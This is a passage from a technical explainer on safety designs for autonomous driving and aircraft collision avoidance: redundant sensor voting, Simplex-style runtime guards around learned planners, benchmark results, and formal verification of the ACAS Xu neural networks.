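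The network soon learns to use radar and lidar, which gives it an error rate of about ε. Camera data can then improve the network's answers only when radar and lidar disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples. If ε is one in 1,000, that is one example in 500, so the network gets very little training signal for learning the camera's pattern. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that joint training can get stuck at this error rate for about 1/ε, or 1,000, times as long as it takes to learn the camera's pattern alone. Training on each sensor separately and taking a majority vote would reduce the error rate to about three in a million.

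The model shows that the problem can occur, but not that it occurs in Waymo's or GM's cars. Developers can reduce it by training each sensor's part of the network separately before joining the parts, or by switching off sensors at random during training. Agarwal lists the ability to pre-train components among the advantages of GM's design.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Separate channels need a rule for settling disagreements. With two channels, the car could brake whenever either reports an obstacle. If each channel independently misses an obstacle with probability ε, both miss it with probability ε². But if each also raises false alarms with probability ε, the car brakes needlessly in about 2ε of checks, or one in 5,000 when ε is one in 10,000.

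With three channels, the car can follow the majority, which makes both kinds of error rare. Voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but not for the position of a lane, because each channel may output a different position.

For such cases, Mobileye uses its primary-guardian-fallback rule. The primary system proposes an answer, such as the path of the lane, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback system's answer.

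Suppose each of the three fails with probability ε, and independently. The car then gets a wrong answer in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

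These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is at most 3ε². Every case requires at least two failures. If ε is one in 10,000, the probability is about 3 in 100 million, compared with 10,000 in 100 million for the primary alone.

The sum leaves out the software that applies the rule. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design, by a researcher named Kopetz, that counts this "decision system" as a fourth component. If the decision system fails, it can pass on a wrong answer even when the other three components work. But its task is simple, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods.

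### How independent are the channels?

The 3ε² result holds only if the three systems fail independently. Suppose a common cause makes all three fail together once in a million times. That is more than 30 times as likely as the 3 in 100 million from independent failures, so it would account for almost all the risk, and improving the individual systems would barely help.

A common cause can be as ordinary as a scene that is difficult for every system. Suppose 1 percent of scenes are difficult, and each system fails in 1 percent of those and in no others. Each system's overall failure rate is still one in 10,000. Even if the systems fail independently within difficult scenes, any given pair fails together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all scenes, or one in a million. That is 100 times the rate expected if failures were independent across all scenes.

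Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between failures in a related result on three sensing subsystems. If any two fail together at most *c* times as often as they would if independent, the bound becomes 3*c*ε². In the difficult-scenes example, *c* is 100 and the bound rises to 3 in a million. The formula remains valid, but using it requires knowing *c*.

Separate channels are attractive because developers can test each one against a modest target. The 2017 paper claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of one death per billion hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 checks, engineers need about 30,000 independent checks without a failure. To show directly that joint failures are rarer than 3 in 100 million, they need about 100 million. Engineers can avoid most of those checks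 by assuming that the channels fail independently, so that assumption needs strong evidence.

The best evidence that the channels are independent is that their sensors work on different physical principles. Darkness, for example, degrades a camera image but not a radar echo. Mobileye can also train the channels separately, so a shortcut learned by one won't necessarily appear in the other.

But the channels can share causes of failure, such as spray or an error in a shared map. Mobileye's methods for saving effort may add others. Its slides describe using software and a powerful lidar to label training data automatically, and distilling one large network into smaller models for different products. If both channels are trained on the same faulty labels, they may make the same mistake despite using different sensors.

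*The Safety Shell* provides some outside evidence about channels that share a fault. Two-channel designs had more collisions when the same kind of fault affected both channels, though they still kept the car safe in two of the seven tests. Adding an unaffected third channel, even one with limited abilities, clearly helped the car continue its journey. The researchers simulated faults that they chose themselves, so the results show the harm a shared fault can do but not how often one occurs in Mobileye's cars.

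Mobileye could test whether the two channels fail independently by running both on the same drives and counting the objects that both miss. If each missed one object in 10,000 independently, engineers would expect no joint misses among 5 million objects. Even two or three would be strong evidence against independence. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz assume independence when they state their theorem, without reporting such a count.

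### A slower layer for unusual scenes

RSS and voting between sensors can't interpret a police officer's gesture. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a layer for such scenes, which Shashua announced in January 2026. A "fast" layer handles steering, braking and immediate safety dozens of times a second. A "slow" layer interprets the scene and changes the car's driving policy, for example by making it give way more readily or avoid overtaking, while the planner still calculates the path.

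According to AllMind's transcript *MBLY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, the slow layer uses a vision-language model in the car and can call on much larger ones in the cloud. Shashua expects it to take over some of the work of remote human operators. He says the layer can run more slowly because it is not safety-critical.

That is true only while the fast layer can prevent any harm from a misinterpretation. If the slow layer fails to recognise a hand signal, the fast layer should still avoid hitting the officer. But at the junction where Waymo's car lost sight of a traffic officer, avoiding a collision depended partly on interpreting the officer correctly.

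Mobileye has also moved further towards learning in its planner. It uses reinforcement learning in simulations with many road users, so that the planner learns how its actions affect theirs. Shashua claims that the company can simulate a billion hours of training overnight. This is consistent with the 2017 argument against simulation, which was about proving that a planner is safe. The fixed formula now has to constrain a planner whose behaviour depends more on training.

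### Certification and deployment

Mobileye (2026) announced the result of a year-long review by the German certification body TÜV SÜD in a May post, *TÜV SÜD Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach for SAE Level 4*. A Level 4 system drives itself within its operational design domain (ODD) without relying on a human to take over. In March, TÜV SÜD had issued a formal recommendation indicating that Mobileye's safety management system meets the requirements of EU regulation 2022/1426.

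The review covered Mobileye's processes, policies and division of responsibility for developing, testing and deploying autonomous vehicles. Uber's fatal crash showed why such management matters. But approving a company's safety management does not measure how often its cars fail. The account of the review comes from Mobileye itself, and the announcement gives no evidence that the sensing channels are independent.

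Driverless service has taken longer than Mobileye planned. In October 2025, the company said it was preparing to commercialise driverless robotaxis from 2026 (Mobileye, 2025). The following July, Volkswagen's subsidiary Moia began offering free rides in Hamburg in self-driving ID. Buzz vans, which use Mobileye Drive. The vans had safety operators aboard, according to Popa (2026) in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*. Moia later started passenger rides on three fixed routes in Florida, also with a human operator, Buzzarena reports in *Face à des ventes qui s'écroulent, Volkswagen change de stratégie*.

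Mobileye also plans to run its own service, with about 100 robotaxis in a large US city from 2027 and roughly 17,000 within five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026). In September 2026, Mobileye claimed that its system accounted for more than 60 percent of Germany's valid Level 4 testing permits, which indicates how widely carmakers are testing the system but not how safely it drives.

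At the end of October, Shashua said that reaching the performance needed to remove the driver was still a critical milestone, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026). The supervised rides in Hamburg and Florida can reveal faults, but, like Tesla's figures for customers' cars, they measure the software and its human supervisor together.

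## Motional and others: a guard around a learned planner

Motional, a Boston company that develops robotaxis, also puts fixed safety checks around a learned planner. In tests on a private track, one of its cars kept stopping for a cyclist because a backup system applied the brakes. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, but the safety driver assumed that it was responding to the cyclist.

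### What stopped the car

Motional ran the tests with MIT researchers, and *Nature* published the results in 2026. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written for Motional, reports that the car detected the cyclist properly, so perception was not at fault. The problem was the planner, an early experimental version. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner lacked the right configuration for detecting cyclists.

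The accounts describe the backup differently. MIT News calls it an emergency braking procedure that acted when the car got too close, and Tomov calls it a safety backup system. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the *Nature* paper, attributes the stop to a rule-based system without naming it. All three agree that the learned planner did not stop the car.

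The driver learned this from a display connected to CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). A learned planner turns sensor data *x* into an internal summary *z*, a long list of numbers that people cannot read, and computes a path from *z*. CW-Net sits between these two steps. It uses *z* to compute scores *c* for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner computes the path from *c*. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes labeled with these concepts, and designed it to make the same driving decisions as the original planner.

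Because the path depends on the scores, the display shows what determined the path. A language model that described the car's behaviour afterwards could give a plausible but false reason. However, the scores are an exact guide only to the planner with CW-Net installed, since the original planner may have used details that no concept covers. Tomov reports that CW-Net and top driving algorithms differed by less than 1 percent in driving performance, so the concepts evidently preserved most of what the tests required.

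The scores also explain only the planner's path, not the car's final movement. A mismatch between the two was the clue in the cyclist test, where the car was stopping for a cyclist while the display showed little sign of one.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner itself was causing the stops, in response to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The same behaviour therefore had a different cause in this test.

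After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, using scenes from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do. Both results support the claim that CW-Net helps people understand a planner, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because predicting a mistake from a computer screen is easier than taking over a moving car in time.

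Motional accepts such risks because it considers hand-written planners a dead end. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, explains that the company's rules conflicted in unforeseen ways as it added more, and that each module discarded information the next one could have used. But he also raises nearly the same objection as the critics, writing that machine learning models "are only as good as the data they are trained on". A guard is one way to use a learned planner without relying on its training data to cover every situation.

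### The Simplex architecture

Such a guard usually follows the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper (recounted in Crenshaw, 2008). It pairs an untrusted planner, which is too complex to verify, with a trusted fallback, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks each command from the planner against a switching condition and hands control to the fallback if the command fails.

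In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

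Driving is harder because no quick check can establish that a command is correct. Sha's monitor only checks whether the fallback could still keep the system stable after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, proven over more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

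*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise version of this guard. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states. No state in *R* is unsafe, and if the fallback takes over in any of them, the next state is also in *R*. The monitor accepts a command only if the command would keep the system in *R* for the next time step. If the system starts in *R*, either the planner's command or the fallback keeps it there at each step. By induction, the system never reaches an unsafe state, and the proof requires no assumption about how the planner works or what data it learned from.

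The proof assumes that the monitor and fallback work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system they share with the planner can remove the protection. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant that relaxes the requirement to verify the fallback. The fallback generates a whole sequence of commands, which the monitor checks and stores for use if a later check fails. The monitor therefore has to do more of the checking, and do it while the system runs.

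### Why the monitor must act early

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, towards a stationary lorry. Its fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 15²/(2 × 6), or 18.75 metres, to stop.

A monitor that triggers the brakes only when the gap reaches 18.75 metres will act too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it may detect the gap up to 0.1 seconds late, and the brakes may take another 0.3 seconds to respond. If the car is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it travels almost 6.2 metres in those 0.4 seconds and reaches 15.8 metres per second. It then brakes but still hits the lorry at about 22 mph.

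To prevent this, the monitor must switch to the fallback if the gap is less than:

15 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² + 15.8²/12 ≈ 27 metres

This is Mobileye's RSS formula for a stationary vehicle ahead, with the delays of the monitor and brakes as the response time. The extra 8 metres or so make no difference to a planner that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared and aims to stop 2 metres short of the lorry, because it never triggers the guard. But the guard will override a planner that brakes later and harder, even if the car would have stopped in time.

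Engineers can reduce such needless interventions with a better switching condition. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method. It shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and switches whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. This is simple but overrides the planner even if the planner is already braking. Another method simulates the proposed command for one step and switches only if the resulting state is unrecoverable. It interferes less but requires a more accurate model of the car.

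In the original design, the fallback also keeps control permanently once it takes over, which would end a robotaxi's trip at the first intervention. Phan and colleagues return control to the planner when a simulation shows that the planner would not trigger the guard again within a set time.

### Lab2Car: fewer collisions, less distance

Motional deployed CW-Net on the road with a wrapper called Lab2Car. Lab2Car treats the planner's path as a rough sketch, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. It works out how far the car can move to each side of the path, and how far along it the car can be at each moment, without hitting anything. An optimiser then finds a smooth path within those limits that stays close to the sketch.

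Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Lab2Car*, tested the wrapper on 1,602 simulated 30-second scenes from Motional's drives in Las Vegas. Using an imitation-learning planner called Urban Driver, they compared a version that followed the sketch regardless of obstacles with one that enforced the limits. Enforcing the limits cut the average number of front collisions per scene from 0.057 to 0.008, but it also cut the average distance driven from 215 to 136 metres. The rate of front collisions fell from one every 3.8 kilometres to one every 17, so driving less does not explain all of the improvement. Some collisions remained because the limits depend on forecasts of other road users' movements.

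The wrapper also braked or accelerated too hard more than three times as often. Heim and colleagues suspected that its requirements conflicted, for example when it had to follow a path that speeds up while braking for an obstacle. When they dropped the requirement to keep to the sketch's timing, the car covered 183 metres per scene. Collisions more than doubled, from 0.008 to 0.019 per scene, though Heim and colleagues describe the loss of safety as small.

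### Replacing a command with the nearest safe one

A guard can also work on the final steering and pedal commands. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added one to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model that uses cameras, lidar and radar. They call it neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

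The guard represents a command as two numbers between −1 and 1: the pedal command *u*, which runs from full braking to full throttle, and the steering command *s*. Four rules cap *u* so that the car avoids obstacles on its planned path, keeps to the speed limit, stops at red lights and yields to pedestrians. A fifth limits *s* at higher speeds so that the car does not lose its grip.

Several of the limits use the stopping-distance formula to find the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time. The further the car is above that speed, the harder the guard makes it brake.

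If the model's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest allowed command, the one with the smallest squared distance from the model's. Because each rule limits only one of the numbers in a command, the guard moves each number that breaks a limit back to that limit. Engineers can trace every correction to a rule. For example, if the model proposes *u* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, and the strictest rule requires *u* to be at most −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4 and steers at 0.1 as proposed.

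Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes come in pairs with the same hazard on the same road. One route in each pair has familiar objects and layouts, and the other changes their appearance and arrangement, so the benchmark directly tests distribution shift.

| | Model alone | Model with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
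| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Driving score, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The abstract's 15 percent improvement is relative, from 70.7 to 81.3 percent on unfamiliar scenes. This is good evidence that simple rules can make up for some gaps in a model's training. Adding the guard made results slightly worse on familiar scenes, where the model already drove well and most interventions were unnecessary. On Bench2Drive, another set of familiar scenarios, clean completions fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent.

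The abstract also claims up to 53 percent fewer safety-critical collisions. That figure is for pedestrians, whom the car hit on 6.3 percent of routes without the guard and 3.0 percent with it. If these percentages refer to the 300 runs on unfamiliar scenes, such collisions fell from 19 runs to 9, and chance could explain part of the drop. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 percent, which is stronger evidence. The results for the model alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. They attribute every difference to the guard, but the comparison would have been cleaner if they had run both versions on the same computers.

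### DriveSafer: safety in training and in use

*DriveSafer* takes a different approach and changes the planner as well as checking its output. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, started with DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that generates paths by starting with noisy versions of typical ones and refining them in two steps. They added three penalties to its training:

total loss = original loss + λ₁ × off-road + λ₂ × too close + λ₃ × jerky

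The first penalty grows with the share of the path that lies off the road, the second as the car comes too close to others, and the third with sudden changes in acceleration. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty. The penalties make unsafe paths less likely but do not rule them out.

When the model is in use, DriveSafer generates alternatives to the model's preferred path. It varies the heading and speed by 5 percent, shifts the path sideways by less than a metre, and adds the model's second and third choices. It scores them all against a map and the forecast positions of other road users, and picks the safest. Unlike a Simplex guard, DriveSafer does not guarantee safety, because even the safest alternative may be dangerous.

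Sural and Rajkumar tested DriveSafer on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. A four-second plan scores zero if the car collides, leaves the drivable area or goes in clearly the wrong direction, which they call a catastrophic failure. DiffusionDrive had 653 catastrophic failures and DriveSafer had 340, or 48 percent fewer. That is still one in 36 scenes, although the benchmark is weighted towards difficult ones.

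Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score barely changed, from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. Sural and Rajkumar attribute the gain partly to the map, which DiffusionDrive does not use as an input, so the comparison measures the value of both the map and the safety method. Traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car, so the result is limited evidence of how the system would handle traffic that does. The result also does not separate the effect of the new training from that of the checks in use.

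### Shared blind spots

The Simplex proof assumes that the monitor receives the true state of the system. On a road, the monitor has only an estimate, and many guards get that estimate from the same perception system as the planner. DriveSafer forecasts other road users' movements with an extra layer on the planner's network. Waymo's validation layer may have the same weakness.

Suppose perception misses a person once in 1,000 encounters, the planner mishandles one in 100 of the people perception detects, and the guard fails to correct one in 1,000 of those mistakes. Without the guard, about 11 encounters in 1,000 go wrong. With it, only about one does, almost always because perception missed the person, so even a perfect guard would hardly lower the number further.

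A guard with its own sensor could do better even if the sensor were much worse. If the sensor missed one person in 100, independently of the car's main perception, the failure rate would fall to about one in 8,000. The rate would be higher if the same cause could make both fail.

The neuro-symbolic guard is partly independent in this way. It takes most of its information from the model's outputs, but also treats any solid radar return on the planned path as an obstacle, whatever the object is. In one test, the model headed for a painted wall it had interpreted as open road, and the radar check stopped the car. But radar cannot detect a red light, so the rule for traffic lights still depends on the model's perception. The guard also enforces only the rules its developers wrote, and none of its five rules covers a closed lane or a stopped school bus, two of the situations that led to Waymo's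 recalls.

### Guards that stop too often or in the wrong place

A guard can prevent almost any collision if it stops the car often enough. In the Fail2Drive tests, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent, and the car ran out of time more often. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the benchmark's driving score, because a car that crashes after a long drive can outscore one that waits for a gap in traffic. A delay and a collision are indeed different kinds of outcome, but passengers will not use a car that rarely arrives, and drivers behind it may take risks to get past.

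Stopping can also be dangerous. In the tests, when the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard found no allowed command and stopped the car. The simulator counted this as a timeout. On a real road, a car that had already begun to cross would be left facing oncoming traffic.

In the terms of the Simplex proof, a stopped car is recoverable only if it remains safe where it is, which depends on other drivers. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must keep it flying. Engineers can address this by giving the guard more options than braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that combine several fallbacks, which enlarges the set of recoverable states and lets the planner drive closer to its limits. However, engineers must then verify each fallback and the rule for choosing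 between them.

### A good guard can hide a bad planner

If the guard works well, the car rarely crashes during testing, even if its planner is poor. Suppose the planner proposes a path that would hit the cyclist in one of every 100 encounters, and the guard prevents 99 percent of these collisions. The car then hits a cyclist once in 10,000 encounters, and there is a 90 percent chance that it completes 1,000 encounters without a crash. The developers may conclude that they have two working layers of protection when they have one. A fault in the guard would then expose every cyclist to the planner's mistakes.

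The same thing can happen during training. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum behind a guard that replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, which then served as the training example. They tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting positions and ended each run at the first unsafe action. Every run included one, because the controllers had never learned from the consequences of their own mistakes. Controllers that received a penalty for each unsafe action produced none. A pendulum is much simpler than a car, but the same problem probably affects any learner whose guard corrects its mistakes without recording them.

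The remedy is to measure the planner separately. In the cyclist example, 1,000 encounters would produce about 10 interventions, so logging them would reveal the problem long before a crash. Heim and colleagues recommend comparing the planner's proposed path with the one the car took, and simulating what would have happened without the wrapper. They did this on a test track, where Urban Driver failed to stop for a vehicle ahead when the wrapper's obstacle limits were switched off. The simulations confirmed that its path would have led to a collision and that the limits would have prevented it. CW-Net can also explain why the planner chose its path.

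### Narrower operating conditions

Restricting where the car drives makes a guard's job easier. At 7 metres per second, about 16 mph, the monitor in the braking example must act at 8 metres instead of 27. The car can be less cautious about distant objects, which are the hardest to detect, and a sudden stop is less likely to cause a crash behind it. But the restriction makes the service less useful, and the guard must still detect whatever is nearby.

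Motional chose its early road tests on this basis. It kept Urban Driver off public roads because the planner repeatedly got stuck after stopping. It tested Lab2Car with a hand-written planner on the Las Vegas Strip, but only in casino pick-up and drop-off areas, where traffic moves slowly, and with a safety driver aboard. The car drove 641 metres among parked cars and pedestrians without a safety-related takeover, far too short a distance to estimate a crash rate.

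## ACAS Xu: neural networks small enough to verify

Motional kept its early road tests to slow-moving areas, which made the guard's task easier. Engineers can also narrow the task of the learned component. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that determines how an uncrewed aircraft should turn when another comes too close. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a version made of neural networks small enough for formal verification to be practical. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

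### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
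- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The original system uses a lookup table, not machine learning. Its designers divided the inputs into a grid of 120 million situations and used dynamic programming to score every advisory in each one. Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of an encounter, so each score takes into account the best choices available later. The designers set the scoring to balance the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the software rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point and looks up the advisory with the best score.

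*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table contains 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers shrank it 180-fold. Older aircraft computers have much less room, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes, and the neural network they trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes.

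The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a small error can change which one ranks first. With ordinary training, the network preserved the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94 percent by penalising errors more heavily if they could change the ranking.

The network also took 50 times as long as a lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and has about 11,000 weights. Only one has to run in each situation, so the set is slightly faster than the table.

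### Training on the whole domain

The limits of training data matter less here because the table supplies the intended answer at every grid point, and the developers trained on all of them. Rare encounters have entries too, so the developers don't have to wait for a fleet to meet them. The inputs are also few and bounded, so software can easily check whether an intruder is faster than any in the table, whereas no simple check can establish whether a camera image resembles the training images.

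Even with complete data, the original large network's advisory differed from the table's at about 2 percent of grid points, or 2.4 million situations. Developers can find these errors by testing every grid point. They cannot test every situation between the points, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, and a network that is right at two neighbouring points may be wrong somewhere between them. Formal verification can cover the situations that testing cannot.

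### Verifying two neurons by hand

Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, together with a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this function a ReLU and write it max(0, *z*). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verification method with a network of one input *x*, two neurons *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

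*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. A verifier can begin by finding the range of each neuron. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it is calculated as if *a* and *b* could both be 1, which they cannot.

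The verifier can then split the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is zero or more, then *a* = *x* and *b* = 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is negative, then *a* = 0 and *b* = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, which cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the property had been that *y* is always at least 0.5, the same cases would have led to a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.2.

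Splitting works because a network becomes a linear formula once the verifier has fixed which neurons are on or off. But each neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier must avoid having to check nearly all of them one by one.

Tighter bounds can remove the need for splitting. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2, so *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the property.

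### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Reluplex looks for a counterexample and proves the property if none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. During the search, it allows neuron values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily and corrects them afterwards.

Suppose Reluplex has to find an input to the two-neuron network between 0 and 1 for which *y* is between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5. It then raises *a* and *x* to 0.5 to match. The total going into the second neuron becomes −0.5, so *b* stays at zero and all the values agree. Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. In larger networks, it splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons often settled all the others.

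They tested ten properties on an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. In these networks, a lower score is better.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| 2. In the same conditions, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
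| 3. If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| 4. If the intruder is close ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows, the advisory is never "clear" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Proved |
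| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. If the intruder is far away after a "strong left" advisory, the next is "clear" | 1 | Proved |

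Of the 171 checks, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left 5 undecided. Almost all the refutations concerned property 2, and Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had specified the wrong property. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the table. The same disagreement had appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

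The proofs were slow. Property 6 took 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers intruders in every direction and at almost every distance and speed.

### Verifiers in 2026

Verification tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools. The competition uses the same ten ACAS Xu properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, making 186 checks in total. Three tools decided every check within the 116-second limit, proving 139 and refuting 47. The leading tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors.

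Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, the best tool decided 160 of 200 checks within 100 seconds each. The organisers of that test had removed the easiest cases, so the tool's success rate on typical images would be higher than 80 percent.

Verifiers are software too and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample for a property they claimed to refute. One tool did so 94 times, and even the overall winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately. Until then, agreement between several tools is useful evidence, though tools that use similar methods may make the same mistakes.

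### When rounding voids a proof

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 when worked from left to right, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1. Rounding can therefore make a verifier accept a false property. Even if a proof is correct for exact arithmetic, rounding on the aircraft's computer may change which advisory it chooses when two scores are almost equal.

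Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and returns to the original equations if the error is too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Engineers can add a safety margin by proving that the best score leads by more than 2*r*, where *r* is the most that rounding can change any score.

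The 2026 competition tightened its rules for the same reason. In earlier years, a counterexample could count even if it missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be judged correct. Now a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when a reference program runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how that program rounds.

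### A correct advisory may come too late

Property 3 concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at more than 950 feet per second. They are less than one second apart. Even if the aircraft receiving the advisory began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 22 feet to the side before they met. "Clear of conflict" would be wrong here, and the networks provably never give it. But preventing the collision would have required an earlier advisory, which the proof doesn't cover.

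The networks' scores are also not the final word on which advisory the aircraft receives. Because sensors are imprecise, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions for the intruder and averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier positions. Suppose, with invented scores, that the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right:

| Intruder's position | Clear | Turn left | Turn right |
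|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Slightly right | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

"Clear" is not the best advisory for either position, but it has the best average score. So proving property 3 for each possible position does not prove it for the complete system. Property 5 still holds after averaging if it holds for every position, because an advisory that scores best for every position also has the best average. ACAS Xu then adjusts the scores, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early, and the proofs also leave out this step.

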